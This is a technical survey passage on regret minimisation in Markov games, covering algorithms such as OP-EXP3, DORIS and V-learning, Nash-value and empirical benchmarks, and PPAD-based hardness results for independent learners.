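If the opponent reveals its policy after each episode, the computational problem remains but the statistical one mostly goes away, because the learner can work out how well each policy it could have used would have done without testing them one at a time.

The algorithm that Liu, Wang and Jin propose, OP-EXP3, treats each whole policy as an action. It estimates the game's transition probabilities from the states and actions it has seen. After an episode it uses this model to estimate the value of every candidate policy against the policy that the opponent has just revealed, with a bonus for parts of the game that it has seldom visited. It then updates the candidates' weights as Hedge does. Its regret against the best Markov policy is of order

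$$\sqrt{H^4S^2A_1A_2K},$$

up to logarithms, where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the learner's and the opponent's numbers of actions. The opponent may be history-dependent. In a game with 10 states, 10 steps and 2 actions each, this comes to about 0.2 per episode after 100 million episodes. But like Hedge over whole policies, it needs $2^{100}$ weights for a game of this size.

Regret is harder to keep low when the learner is compared with history-dependent policies, because a policy chosen in hindsight can be fitted to each episode separately. Consider a game with one state and 20 steps, in which the only reward comes at the last step and is 1 if the two players choose the same of two actions, and 0 otherwise. In each episode the opponent fixes its 20 actions in advance by flipping coins, so any learner earns 1/2 on average. But 19 coin flips can come out in 524,288 ways, so over 1,000 episodes the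 opponent's first 19 actions nearly always identify the episode. A history-dependent policy chosen in hindsight can therefore match the opponent's last action almost every time, and it earns almost 1 per episode. The learner's regret is about 500, even if it sees every action the opponent takes. Liu, Wang and Jin use this game to prove a lower bound on regret of order $\min(K,2^H)$ over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps. They also show that regret against history-dependent policies stays sublinear if the number of different policies the opponent uses grows more slowly than $\sqrt K$.

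*Decentralized Optimistic Hyperpolicy Mirror Descent* (Zhan, Lee and Yang, 2022) extends the approach to games with too many states for a table. Its algorithm, DORIS, keeps a probability distribution over policies, called a hyperpolicy, and draws one policy from it for each episode. After the episode, DORIS reweights all the policies by Hedge's rule, using optimistic estimates of how each would have done against the opponent's revealed policy. It gets these estimates by fitting functions from a class chosen in advance. Under assumptions about that class, regret grows as $\sqrt K$, and if all the players use DORIS, their average play approaches a CCE.

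Players using DORIS don't need a central controller, but each has to find out the others' policies after every episode, which is far more than an independent learner sees. Zhan and colleagues also apply DORIS to a single agent that has to respect constraints, such as a budget, by treating the problem as a zero-sum game against an imaginary opponent. The requirement is no obstacle there because the agent can compute the opponent's policy itself.

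### The value of the game as a benchmark

A learner that sees only its own rewards can still hope to do as well as if it had known the game and played it safely. Let $V^\star$ be the most that the learner can guarantee per episode, whatever the others do:

$$V^\star=\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_{-1}}V_1^{\pi_1\times\pi_{-1}},\qquad \mathrm{NashReg}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^K\big(V^\star-V_1^{\pi^k}\big).$$

The sum on the right is Nash-value regret. It is never larger than external regret, because the policy that guarantees $V^\star$ is one of the fixed policies in the external benchmark. It can be much smaller. Suppose an opponent plays Rock in the first half of 10,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors and Paper in the second half. A learner that picks its moves uniformly at random averages 0, the value of the game, and has no Nash-value regret. Always playing Paper would have earned 5,000, so the learner's external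 regret is 5,000.

With several opponents, $V^\star$ is the value the learner can guarantee even if they all collude against it. For a driver at the crossing in the matrix-game example, $V^\star$ is 3/4, less than the 7/8 that drivers average by taking turns.

A learner that sees the opponent's actions can achieve Nash-value regret of order $\sqrt K$. It can keep a value estimate for each state and each pair of actions, and solve the resulting matrix game each time it acts. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* analyses a form of Q-learning that does this, with regret of order $\sqrt{H^5SA_1A_2K}$. Here $A_2$ is the number of joint actions available to the opponents, so the bound grows exponentially with the number of opponents.

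The same paper adapts V-learning for a learner that doesn't see the opponent's actions. The learner doesn't need to output a policy, because regret concerns its play during training. But the usual learning rate $\alpha_t=(H+1)/(H+t)$ no longer gives a useful bound, because the estimates then count each reward with a total weight of $1+1/H$ instead of 1. In self-play, the proof compares an upper estimate with a lower one that contains the same excess, so most of it cancels. Here the proof has to compare the upper estimate with the learner's actual reward, so the excess doesn't cancel and can reach $H$ per episode.

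The remedy is to forget faster, with $\alpha_t=(GH+1)/(GH+t)$ for some $G\ge1$. The regret bound is then of order

$$\sqrt{GH^5SAK}+\frac{KH}{G}+H^2S .$$

A larger $G$ shrinks the excess but makes the estimates noisier, because they rely on fewer recent visits. The best choice of $G$ gives regret of order $H^2(SA)^{1/3}K^{2/3}$ when $K$ is at least $H^3SA$. In a game with 10 states, 10 steps, 10 actions and a billion episodes, this $G$ is about 22, so the estimates rely mostly on the latest 1/215 of the visits to each state. The regret is then of order 0.5 per episode.

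V-learning's bound doesn't depend on the number of opponents, as in self-play. Against nine opponents with ten actions each, it falls below 10 points per episode, the most a player can lose, after roughly 100,000 episodes. The bound for the Q-learning method takes about $10^{14}$ episodes to fall that far.

### Between the two benchmarks

Nash-value regret gives the learner no credit for exploiting a weak opponent. Against an opponent that never changes, a learner with zero Nash-value regret may be far from the best response, although any standard single-agent algorithm would find it. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, therefore introduced a stronger benchmark in February 2026. ("Uninformed" means that the learner can't see the opponent's actions.) They assume that the opponent plays some Markov policy in each episode, and they compute the value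 of the game as if, in every state, it could use only the mixed strategies that it actually used there at some point in the run:

$$V^{\mathrm{emp}}_h(s)=\max_{x}\min_{1\le k\le K}\mathbb E_{a_1\sim x,\;a_{-1}\sim\pi^k_{-1,h}(\cdot\mid s)}\big[r_{1,h}(s,\mathbf a)+V^{\mathrm{emp}}_{h+1}(s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The sum of $V^{\mathrm{emp}}_1(s_1)-V_1^{\pi^k}$ over all episodes is the empirical Nash-value regret. It lies between Nash-value regret and external regret, and equals external regret if the opponent never changes its policy.

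In the rock-paper-scissors example, the opponent used only Rock and Paper. Playing Paper two thirds of the time and Scissors one third earns an average of 1/3 per round against either move, and no other mixture guarantees more. The three benchmarks per round are 0 for the Nash value, 1/3 for the empirical value and 1/2 for the best fixed move in hindsight. If the opponent plays Scissors even once, the empirical value drops to 0 because the opponent has then used all three moves.

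Liu, Luo and colleagues use the stage-based form of V-learning, but let the stage lengths grow by a factor $1+\eta$ with an adjustable $\eta$ in place of $1/H$. Their final algorithm has empirical Nash-value regret of order

$$\min\Big\{\sqrt K+(CK)^{1/3},\ \sqrt{LK}\Big\},$$

leaving out the factors for $H$, $S$, $A$ and logarithms. Here $L$ is one more than the number of times the opponent changes its policy. The quantity $C$ adds up, over all steps and episodes, how far the opponent's mixed strategy is from a fixed one, which is the most damaging mixture of the strategies it used in that state. It is zero for an opponent that never changes and at most $HK$.

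For a fixed opponent the bound is therefore of order $\sqrt K$, which settles the open question of whether V-learning can achieve this rate in an ordinary decision process. In the worst case it is of order $K^{2/3}$. Over a million episodes, these rates are 1,000 and 10,000. An opponent that changes once, halfway through, can have a $C$ proportional to $K$, but its $L$ is 2, so the bound is about 1,400. With more than about 100 changes, the bound based on $L$ is no better than the worst-case bound.

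The algorithm doesn't need to know $C$ or $L$. After each episode, it takes the value its estimates predicted at the start, subtracts the reward it collected, and adds the result to a running total. Against a fixed opponent this total stays below a known limit of order $\sqrt K$, so a larger total means the opponent has changed, and the algorithm restarts. After four restarts it tries one run with a smaller $\eta$, which makes the stages shorter and suits a more changeable opponent. If that run also exceeds its limit, the algorithm allows sixteen more restarts before trying a still smaller $\eta$, and so on.

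### Why stepwise estimates lag behind

Whether anything better than $K^{2/3}$ was possible in the worst case remained open until November 2026, when Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, explained what holds V-learning back and found a way around it. (They describe low external regret as well established for learners who see the opponent's actions. The results that fit this description are for Nash-value regret, and the lower bound by Liu, Wang and Jin rules out the external version in general.)

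The difficulty already appears in a game with two steps. Suppose the learner reaches the same second-step state in each of a million episodes and has only one action there. The opponent lets it earn 1 in that state for the first 990,000 episodes and 0 for the last 10,000. If the learner estimates the state's value as the average reward so far, the estimate falls only from 1 to 0.99. According to these estimates, the learner loses at most 0.01 in each of the last 10,000 episodes, or at most 100 in total, but it actually loses 10,000.

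The learner at step 1 relies on these estimates. If it had another route to a state that reliably gives a reward of 1, it would have almost no reason to switch during the 10,000 bad episodes.

Shorter memories reduce the lag, but they also make a learner forget what it knows about its own actions. If the memory covers $W$ episodes, the lag costs up to about $W$, and having to learn each local decision afresh every $W$ episodes costs about $K/\sqrt W$. For a million episodes this gives:

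| Length of memory $W$ | Cost of lag | Cost of relearning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 3,200 |

The best compromise is $W=K^{2/3}$, which gives regret also of order $K^{2/3}$. Liu, Luo and colleagues prove that for stage-based V-learning with any fixed $\eta$ up to 1/2, there is a game with two steps and a handful of states and actions in which the Nash-value regret is at least $K^{2/3}/192$. If the stages are short, the hard case has a fixed opponent and rewards so noisy that the learner can't identify its worst action before the next restart. If the stages are long, the hard case has a safe state and a risky one, and the opponent makes the risky one worse at some point during a stage.

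In both cases the opponent changes its policy at most once. The February algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt K$ against such opponents, because it detects the change and restarts. So the theorem applies to a fixed $\eta$, not to every method based on V-learning.

### A weaker benchmark for opponents who move second

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives a bound of order $\sqrt K$ for a related problem, in which an agent has only a partial description of its environment. For example, a robot in a kitchen might know fixed probabilities for how objects move, but only a set of possible behaviours for the people around it. At each step an adversary, "nature", picks any behaviour from the set, and may do so after seeing what the agent has done. This makes the problem a zero-sum game in which the players take turns.

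Their regret is of order $H\sqrt{S^3AK}$ if the total reward of an episode is at most 1. The estimation method resembles a prediction market. Each hypothesis about the environment acts as a bettor against the agent's current forecast, and the agent sets its forecast so that the bettors' total wealth can't grow. If a true hypothesis often disagreed with the forecast, it would eventually hold more than the total wealth, which is impossible, so the forecast can't be badly wrong for long. As with OP-EXP3, the drawback is computing time.

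The benchmark is what the agent could guarantee if nature always moved second, and in games with simultaneous moves this can be much less than the Nash value. In matching pennies, player 1 can guarantee 1/2 by flipping a coin, but only because the opponent has to choose before seeing the result. An opponent who sees it first can always choose the other side, so the turn-based value is 0. A learner who earns nothing in 10,000 rounds has no regret by Appel and Kosoy's measure but a Nash-value regret of 5,000. Their bound doesn't show whether one player can keep Nash-value regret low when moves are simultaneous.

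### Regret of order √K

The November algorithm removes the lag by replacing the separate value estimates for each state with a long list of candidate tables. Each table $u$ is a complete guess at the game's values, with a number $u_h(s)$ for every state at every step after the first. One table on the list is close to the empirical Nash values, and the learner has to find out which tables to trust.

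After each step, the learner can compare a table with what happened by computing the surplus

$$r_h+u_{h+1}(s_{h+1})-u_h(s_h),$$

where $u$ counts as 0 at step 1 and after the last step. A negative surplus means that the table promised more than it delivered. Over a whole episode, the surpluses of a single table add up to exactly the total reward, because each $u_h(s_h)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus. A table therefore can't hide a loss at step 2 from the learner at step 1, which is what happened in the example of the million episodes. And if the table is right and the learner plays the best mixed strategy for it, the average surplus after step 1 is never negative, whichever of its strategies the opponent uses.

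The learner keeps one weight $w(u)$ for each table, shared by all states, which reflects how well the table has done over whole episodes. It also keeps a local policy $\pi_h(a\mid s,u)$ for each table at each state, which is a mixed strategy for that state, assuming the table is right. After each episode, a single mirror-descent step updates both, using the surpluses at the states the learner visited. For actions it didn't take, the learner estimates the surplus much as Exp3 does.

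When it acts, the learner mixes the local policies:

$$\pi_{1,h}(a\mid s)=\sum_u q_h(u\mid s)\,\pi_h(a\mid s,u).$$

The mixing weights $q_h(u\mid s)$ can differ from state to state and need not equal $w(u)$. This freedom controls the discrepancy between the learner's records and its real reward.

Suppose that at step 1 the learner puts weight 0.9 on a table that values the next state at 0.9, and weight 0.1 on a table that values it at 0.2. The step-1 surplus then includes a prediction of 0.83. If the learner weighs the two tables equally at step 2, it subtracts only 0.55, so the recorded surpluses exceed the real reward by 0.28. If it puts all its weight on the first table at step 2, it subtracts 0.9, and the records understate the reward by 0.07, which does no harm. In general, favouring the most optimistic table in every state ensures that the records never exceed the real reward.

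But the most optimistic table may have a tiny overall weight $w(u)$, and the updates involve the ratio $q_h(u\mid s)/w(u)$, so relying on such a table makes them very noisy. Before every episode the learner therefore chooses the mixing weights by solving an optimisation problem. It minimises the discrepancy plus a penalty for noise, in the worst case over every way in which the opponent could make the states change. Liu, Luo and colleagues prove that this worst case is always small, in proportion to the learning rate. A smaller learning rate makes the algorithm slower to find the right table, and balancing the two effects gives an empirical Nash-value regret of order

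$$H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK},$$

up to logarithms, against any opponent, including one that sees the learner's policy before choosing its own.

In this bound, $S$ counts a state separately for each step at which it can occur. With the count used elsewhere, the bound can be as large as $H^{5/2}S\sqrt{AK}$. For 10 states, 10 steps and 10 actions, it is smaller than the $K^{2/3}$ bound for V-learning only after about 100 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. No algorithm's regret can grow more slowly with $K$ or $A$, because the lower bound for single-agent problems already contains the factor $\sqrt{AK}$. The upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of $\sqrt{HS}$.

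The algorithm is far too slow to use. Its list has to contain a table close to the right one, so it includes every combination of values on a fine grid, up to $(HK+1)^S$ tables. For the open-and-shut game over only 1,000 episodes, the grid has 2,001 possible values for each of the two states at step 2 and 1,001 for each at step 3. That makes about four trillion tables, whereas V-learning handles the same game with a few dozen numbers. The computing time per episode grows as the number of tables to the power 3.5, which comes to roughly $10^{44}$ operations here.

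Running a bandit algorithm over all deterministic policies already gave regret of order $\sqrt K$, but that bound includes the number of policies, so it is vacuous for any realistic number of episodes. The new algorithm needs only a realistic number of episodes, but it takes an impractical amount of computation. It is not known whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve the same rate. The 3-SAT argument doesn't rule this out, because it concerns external regret, and V-learning already achieves sublinear Nash-value regret in polynomial time.

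## Can all players keep regret low if they use the same algorithm?

The combination lock and the 3-SAT game rely on an opponent that does not arise in self-play. In matrix games, learning is much easier in self-play, where optimistic Hedge achieves fast rates. So all players might be able to keep regret low in Markov games, even though a single player can't do so against every opponent.

Foster and colleagues proved that, in games with general rewards, no efficient algorithm gives each player sublinear regret against history-dependent policies when all players run it independently. Their proof relies on assumptions that most complexity theorists accept.

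### Three impossibility theorems

In the theorems below, $n$ is the size of a game, meaning the largest of $S$, $A$, $H$ and the number of binary digits in any one reward or transition probability.

- If PPAD ≠ P, no polynomial-time algorithm can take the description of any two-player Markov game and produce a sequence of product Markov policies that gives both players sublinear regret.
- If PPAD is not contained in RP, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for every three-player game, even if the policies may depend on history.
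- If the algorithm has to find out about an $m$-player game by querying it, it needs at least $2^{\Omega(m)}$ queries (exponentially many in $m$) to give every player sublinear regret, however long it computes.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. RP also allows randomised algorithms that find a solution with probability at least 2/3 and otherwise report failure. PPAD contains the problem of computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player matrix game. (The introduction to the preprint misprints the second condition as "PPAD ⊆ RP". The formal corollary has it the right way round.)

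"Sublinear" sets a low bar here. For any constant $C>4$, the first theorem already rules out producing $n^C$ policies with an average regret of $n^{-1/C}$, as a share of the most an episode can pay. With $C=10$ and $n=1{,}000$, that would mean $10^{30}$ episodes and an average regret of half the maximum reward. (The theorem concerns how running time grows with $n$, so it doesn't settle any single game.)

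The theorems hold even if a central computer that knows every reward and transition probability picks the policies for all players. This computer can easily find a CCE by backward induction, and a sequence with zero regret always exists, since the players could use the same Nash equilibrium in every episode. The problem is hard because each policy in the sequence must be a product policy. Independent learners can't avoid this requirement because they have no common source of randomness.

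### Equilibria made of few policies

If every player has low regret over $K$ episodes, their average play is an approximate CCE that mixes only $K$ product policies. Foster and colleagues call the task of finding such an equilibrium SparseCCE. For $K=1$, this task is the same as finding a Nash equilibrium. Larger mixtures should be easier to find, and this is true in matrix games. For example, with 1,000 actions per player, Hedge finds a 0.1-approximate CCE that mixes about 350 product strategies.

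Markov games differ because an episode has several steps, so a player who deviates can learn during the episode which part of the mixture it is facing. Take rock-paper-scissors again, and suppose the players cycle through the six pairs of moves that don't tie, one pair per episode. If an episode is a single round, neither player has any external regret. Now suppose an episode has ten rounds in a single state, and both players repeat their move throughout. Any fixed sequence of ten moves still averages 0, so neither player has regret against Markov policies. But a player who sees its reward in the first round can work out the opponent's move and win the other nine rounds. This earns 9 per episode on average, so each player's average regret against history-dependent policies is 9.

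Foster and colleagues build their hard games on the same idea. They start with a two-player matrix game with $A$ actions per player, whose Nash equilibria are hard to find, and let the players repeat it $R$ times per episode. They play each round at an odd step, in one common state. The joint action then leads to a state that records it, so both players see what the other did. Actions in that state have no effect, and the game returns to the common state for the next round. With 100 actions per player, this takes 10,001 states.

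A Markov policy can't depend on earlier rounds in this game, because each round starts from the same state. In episode $k$, player $i$ therefore has one mixed strategy $p_{i,t}^k$ for each round $t$, fixed in advance.

### Working out which policy is in use

Suppose that player 2 follows the average play, so it draws an episode number $k^\star$ at random and uses its policy from that episode. Player 1 deviates. It knows the list of $K$ policies but not which one player 2 drew. After seeing player 2's actions $b_1,\dots,b_{t-1}$, it can weight the candidates by how well each explains them, and predict the next action:

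$$w_t(k)=\frac{\prod_{u<t}p_{2,u}^{k}(b_u)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\prod_{u<t}p_{2,u}^{j}(b_u)},\qquad \hat q_t=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_t(k)\,p_{2,t}^{k}.$$

This is Bayes' rule with equal prior weights. In online learning it is called Vovk's aggregating algorithm, and it amounts to Hedge with a logarithmic loss. For example, suppose there are only two candidates, and player 2 plays Heads in every round with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second. After three Heads in a row, the odds are 729 to 1 in favour of the first.

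The forecasts can't be badly wrong for long, because their total log loss over the episode exceeds the true policy's by at most $\ln K$. The probability that $\hat q_1,\dots,\hat q_R$ together give to the whole sequence of actions is the average of the probabilities that the $K$ candidates give it. The true policy $k^\star$ is one of the candidates, so this average is at least $1/K$ times the probability that $k^\star$ gives the sequence, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

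Pinsker's inequality turns this loss into a distance between distributions. Let $d_t$ be the total variation distance between $\hat q_t$ and player 2's true strategy, which is the most by which the two can disagree about the probability of any event. Then the expected sum of $d_t^2$ is at most $\tfrac12\ln K$, and so

$$\frac1R\sum_{t=1}^{R}\mathbb E[d_t]\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{2R}} .$$

With a million candidate policies and 10,000 rounds, the average error is at most 0.026. Some candidates may be too similar to tell apart, but this doesn't matter because player 1 only needs to predict the next action.

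### From low regret to a Nash equilibrium

In each round, player 1 plays a best reply to $\hat q_t$. This earns at most $2d_t$ less than a best reply to player 2's true strategy, because the forecast can overestimate the payoff of the chosen action by up to $d_t$ and underestimate the payoff of the best action by up to $d_t$. Player 2 can deviate in the same way.

Now suppose that no pair of strategies $(p_{1,t}^k,p_{2,t}^k)$ in the whole record is an $\epsilon_0$-approximate Nash equilibrium of the matrix game. Then in every round of every episode, at least one player could gain more than $\epsilon_0$ by switching to a best reply. The two deviations together gain more than $\epsilon_0-4\sqrt{\ln K/(2R)}$ per round. If each player's average regret is at most $\delta$ per round, they can't gain more than $2\delta$ together. So the record must contain a pair of strategies that is an approximate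 Nash equilibrium with an error of at most

$$2\delta+4\sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{2R}} .$$

For a million episodes, 10,000 rounds and $\delta=0.05$, this is 0.21. A million times as many episodes would raise it only to 0.25, because it depends on the logarithm of $K$.

An efficient low-regret algorithm would therefore give an efficient way to compute Nash equilibria. Given a matrix game, one would build the repeated game, run the algorithm, and check all $KR$ pairs of strategies in its output. Each check is quick because it only requires finding each player's best reply. The procedure never runs the deviating policies, which appear only in the proof. The argument doesn't apply to two-player zero-sum games, because their Nash equilibria are easy to compute.

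Foster and colleagues get a stronger result from a stronger assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis (ETH) for PPAD. The standard PPAD problem uses an enormous graph, described by a rule that gives each node's neighbours. Every node has at most one arrow leading in and one leading out. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end. The hypothesis is that this takes exponential time. If so, there is a fixed level of average regret that no algorithm can guarantee in every two-player game using only $n^{o(\log n)}$ Markov policies and $n^{o(\log n)}$ time, even though these limits can exceed any polynomial.

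### What the third player is for

This proof fails if the policies in the sequence can depend on history, because the other player can then respond to a deviation. Two players might agree on a sequence of actions that is far from a Nash equilibrium of the matrix game. If one departs from it, the other keeps the deviator's rewards as low as possible for the rest of the episode. Such threats can make repeated games easier to solve than games played once. In 2005, Littman and Stone found a polynomial-time algorithm for Nash equilibria of repeated two-player games.

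Foster and colleagues add a third player who can't be threatened, using a construction that Borgs and colleagues published in 2008. They call this player the kibitzer, a Yiddish word for an onlooker who offers advice. In each round the kibitzer names one of the two original players and an action for that player. Its reward is what that player would have gained by switching to the action, and that player loses the same amount. The other original player gets 0. (Shifting and rescaling all rewards to lie between 0 and 1 doesn't affect the argument.)

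In rock-paper-scissors, suppose player 1 plays Rock, player 2 plays Paper and the kibitzer advises player 1 to play Scissors. Player 1 scored −1 and would have scored 1 with Scissors, so the kibitzer gets 2, player 1 gets −2 and player 2 gets 0. If both players mix uniformly, the kibitzer gets 0 on average whatever it advises.

The argument has three steps.

1. Each original player can secure about 0 per round, whatever the kibitzer does, by predicting the others as above and playing a best reply. There is then no better action for the kibitzer to recommend. In an approximate CCE no player can gain much by deviating, so each original player must already earn about 0 or more.
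2. The three rewards add up to 0 in every round, so the kibitzer earns about 0 or less.
3. The kibitzer could deviate too, by predicting the players' strategies and recommending the most profitable switch. The players can't punish it, because the best advice against players who randomise independently never has a negative expected gain. Since the kibitzer can't gain much by deviating either, the most profitable switch must usually be worth very little, which means that the predicted strategies are close to a Nash equilibrium of the matrix game.

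To extract the equilibrium, the reduction simulates one episode in which the kibitzer deviates, and tests the predicted strategies after each round. Checking every strategy in the record is infeasible, because a history-dependent policy has a different one for each of exponentially many histories. The simulation succeeds with probability at least 1/3, so a few repetitions are enough. The theorem needs the assumption about RP because the reduction is randomised.

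The players' policies must also fit into a program of polynomial size so that the algorithm can write them down. The hard game here has only one state. Foster and colleagues encode the joint action in the last digits of the rewards so that the players can see one another's actions.

It is an open question whether the problem stays hard for two players with history-dependent policies. Littman and Stone's algorithm also extends to repeated games of fixed length, so simply repeating a hard matrix game won't prove that it does.

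### When the game is unknown

With a constant number of players, an algorithm can query every joint action and then compute an equilibrium. With 40 players and two actions each, a single state has about a trillion joint actions. Rubinstein proved in 2016 that any algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in $m$ to find an approximate Nash equilibrium of $m$-player games with two actions each. Adding a kibitzer to these games gives the third theorem.

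A query specifies a step, a state and a joint action, and returns every player's reward and the exact probabilities of the next state. This is more than any episode of play reveals. The numbers of states, steps and actions per player are polynomial in $m$, but reducing every player's average regret below a small constant divided by $m$ takes exponentially many queries, unless the sequence of policies is itself exponentially long. If each episode yields a polynomial amount of information, the players need exponentially many episodes.

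By contrast, the number of players hardly affects Exp3's regret in a matrix game or the number of episodes V-learning needs to learn a CCE. Many players can therefore learn an equilibrium efficiently in a Markov game, but they can't all have low regret while they play.

### What this means for V-learning

V-learning players use product Markov policies during training and compute them in polynomial time. The first theorem therefore implies that these policies can't guarantee both players sublinear regret in every two-player game if PPAD ≠ P. The papers that introduced V-learning had left open whether they could.

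The coin example left open whether a better bandit algorithm or learning rate would solve the problem. The theorem shows that no efficient choice would, and neither would any other efficient method whose players use Markov policies. But this is a worst-case result, and it gives neither a specific game in which V-learning's regret is high nor an estimate of how often that happens in practice.

V-learning's output policy is an approximate CCE, and the theorem does not rule it out because it is a mixture of an enormous number of product policies. Foster and colleagues put the number at up to $K^{KHS+1}$, which is about $10^{18{,}003}$ for 1,000 episodes of the open-and-shut game. The number is so large because the players draw a new past episode at every step. Even a deviator who knew all the draws so far would face a new mixture at the next step, so it could not exploit a single opponent policy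 for the rest of the episode.

### Games in tree form

Game theorists often describe games such as poker by a tree with a node for every history of play. Anagnostides, Kalavasis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Complexity of Computing Sparse Equilibria*, adapted the argument to such games. Consider a learning algorithm that takes polynomial time per round, in three-player games with $N$ nodes. Under the ETH for PPAD, there is a constant such that the algorithm can need at least

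$$2^{(\log_2 N)^{1/2-o(1)}}$$

rounds before every player's average regret falls below it. If $N=2^{100}$, this is about 1,000 rounds, ignoring the $o(1)$. The bound holds even if the players update in turn, each seeing the others' latest strategies, which is a common trick in poker programs.

This barrier is much weaker than the one for Markov games. Polynomial-time algorithms with low regret exist for tree-form games, though the known ones may need roughly $N$ rounds. The barriers differ because a Markov game can reuse the same states when a matrix game is repeated, while a tree needs a separate copy of what follows each history, so every repetition multiplies its size.

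The lower bound also applies to Hedge in ordinary matrix games, because a player can efficiently simulate Hedge over all its strategies for a tree-form game. Plain and optimistic Hedge need at least $2^{(\log_2\log_2A)^{1/2-o(1)}}$ rounds to reach a certain constant average regret, whatever the step size. This bound grows far more slowly than the $\ln A$ in Hedge's upper bound, but Anagnostides and colleagues describe it as the first lower bound for these algorithms that depends on the size of the game.

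### Discounted games

In a discounted game without a last step, a single agent can efficiently find a near-optimal stationary policy. With more than one player, *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* proves that finding a stationary Markov CCE is PPAD-hard, even with two players and a discount factor of 1/2.

The hard games are turn-based, meaning that in each state only one player's action matters. There is then nothing to correlate within a state, so a stationary CCE is no easier to find than a stationary Nash equilibrium.

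Finding a "perfect" CCE, in which no player can gain by deviating whichever state play starts from, is PPAD-hard even with a constant error. If the condition only has to hold from the game's given starting state, the proof shows hardness for errors of order $1/S$. Extending it to a constant error requires a further conjecture, known as "PCP for PPAD".

Hardness results for turn-based games left open whether the problem is still hard when players can correlate their actions. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) studies games in which all players affect the rewards but a single player controls the transitions. Finding an approximate stationary Markov CCE in these games is PPAD-complete, even with two players, two actions each and a fixed discount factor.

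These results and those of Foster and colleagues don't imply one another. A stationary CCE can correlate the players' actions in every state, so it need not be a mixture of few product policies. Foster and colleagues also allow policies that depend on the step. Backward induction works if policies can be both step-dependent and correlated, but Garrido-Merchán points out that the players still need shared randomness to play the resulting policy.

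Until September 2026, achieving low regret itself had been proved hard only in games with a fixed number of undiscounted steps. Yorulmaz and colleagues then extended the result to discounted games, assuming the ETH for PPAD. They showed that for any rational discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and any polynomial limit on the number of product Markov policies in the mixture, there is a power of $1/n$ such that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a mixture that is a CCE to within that error, even with two players.

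The proof repeats a hard matrix game for $H$ steps and then moves to a state where nothing more happens. Because later rewards are discounted, the construction scales down the earlier ones until every round has the same weight, $\gamma^{H-1}$. An error of $\epsilon$ in the discounted game therefore becomes an error of $\epsilon/\gamma^{H-1}$ in the repeated one. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $H=100$, the error grows by a factor of about 34,000.

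To keep this factor polynomial in $n$, the number of rounds can grow only like $\ln n$. That is just enough for a deviator to identify one of polynomially many policies, but only up to a constant error. The proof therefore needs matrix games in which even a Nash equilibrium with a constant error is hard to find, and it relies on the stronger hypothesis for that hardness. The same paper also gives a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm (roughly $n^{\log n}$) for independent learners, so there is little room to improve either the algorithm or the hardness result.

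### Ways around the theorems

Shared randomness removes the obstacle. The players can run V-learning for the first $K^{2/3}$ episodes, then use a common random seed to play its output policy for the rest. Their regret is of order $K^{2/3}$. With 10 states, 10 steps, 10 actions and $K=10^{12}$, they would train for 100 million episodes and then lose at most about 0.3 of a possible 10 points per episode, ignoring constants and logarithms.

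The same approach works with any efficient method for learning a CCE. Foster and colleagues conclude that shared randomness is too strong an assumption for a separate theory of regret, because it makes achieving low regret nearly the same problem as computing an equilibrium. Yorulmaz and colleagues ask whether a weaker form of coordination would also be enough.

Another option is to measure regret against a smaller class of policies. The deviating policies in the proofs need memory because they identify the opponent's policy from its earlier actions in the episode. In the ten-round version of rock-paper-scissors, players with a regret of 9 per episode had no regret against Markov policies. Erez and colleagues have an algorithm that gives all players sublinear regret against Markov policies.

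The players can also play more episodes. Once $\ln K$ is comparable to the number of rounds in an episode, a deviator no longer has time to learn which of the $K$ policies it is facing. If each player's average regret is 0.1 per round and episodes last 1,000 rounds, the formula above guarantees a strategy pair within 0.5 of a Nash equilibrium only when $K$ is below about 77,000. With ten-round episodes, it guarantees nothing useful, even for small $K$.

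With enough episodes, Hedge over all history-dependent policies gives low regret against any opponent, if the players learn how each policy would have done. In a game with two states, two actions and ten steps, its bound on average regret per episode falls to 10% of the maximum reward after about 24 million episodes. With twenty steps, this takes about 25 trillion episodes. The algorithm is also even less feasible to compute than Hedge over Markov policies.

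## What regret guarantees remain possible in general-sum games?

The hardness theorems rule out combining three properties: a polynomial-time algorithm, policies that the players draw independently, and low regret against deviations that use memory. Each known positive result drops one. Erez and colleagues measure regret only against Markov policies. Yorulmaz and colleagues allow the number of episodes to grow exponentially with the length of an episode. A group of algorithms for the full-information setting does not guarantee low regret during play and instead outputs a correlated policy at the end.

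### A learner that doesn't hold on to old leads

Erez and colleagues put a swap-regret learner at every state and step. Each one uses the Blum–Mansour construction, with one copy of a simpler learner per action. Under full feedback the player learns $Q_{i,h}^{\pi^k}(s,\cdot)$ after episode $k$, and copy $a$ receives this vector multiplied by the probability with which the player chose $a$. Call the result $g^k$. The copy then makes two updates:

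$$\tilde x^{k}=\arg\max_x\big\{\eta\langle x,g^k\rangle-D(x,\tilde x^{k-1})\big\},\qquad x^{k+1}=\arg\max_x\big\{\eta\langle x,g^k\rangle-D(x,\tilde x^{k})\big\}.$$

This is optimistic mirror descent. The first update chooses a strategy that does well on the latest rewards while staying close to the previous strategy, as measured by $D$. The second repeats this step on the assumption that the next reward vector will resemble the last one. The copy must give every action a probability of at least some small $\zeta$.

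If $D$ is the relative entropy and there is no floor $\zeta$, the first update is the same as Hedge's. The floor helps when the weights shift. In the earlier example, the first 5,000 episodes favoured action $a$ but didn't count, and the next 5,000 favoured $b$ and did. Hedge lost about 4,970. With a floor of 0.01 and the same step size, mirror descent never favours $a$ by more than 99 to 1, so it returns to even odds about 195 episodes after the change and loses about 240 in total.

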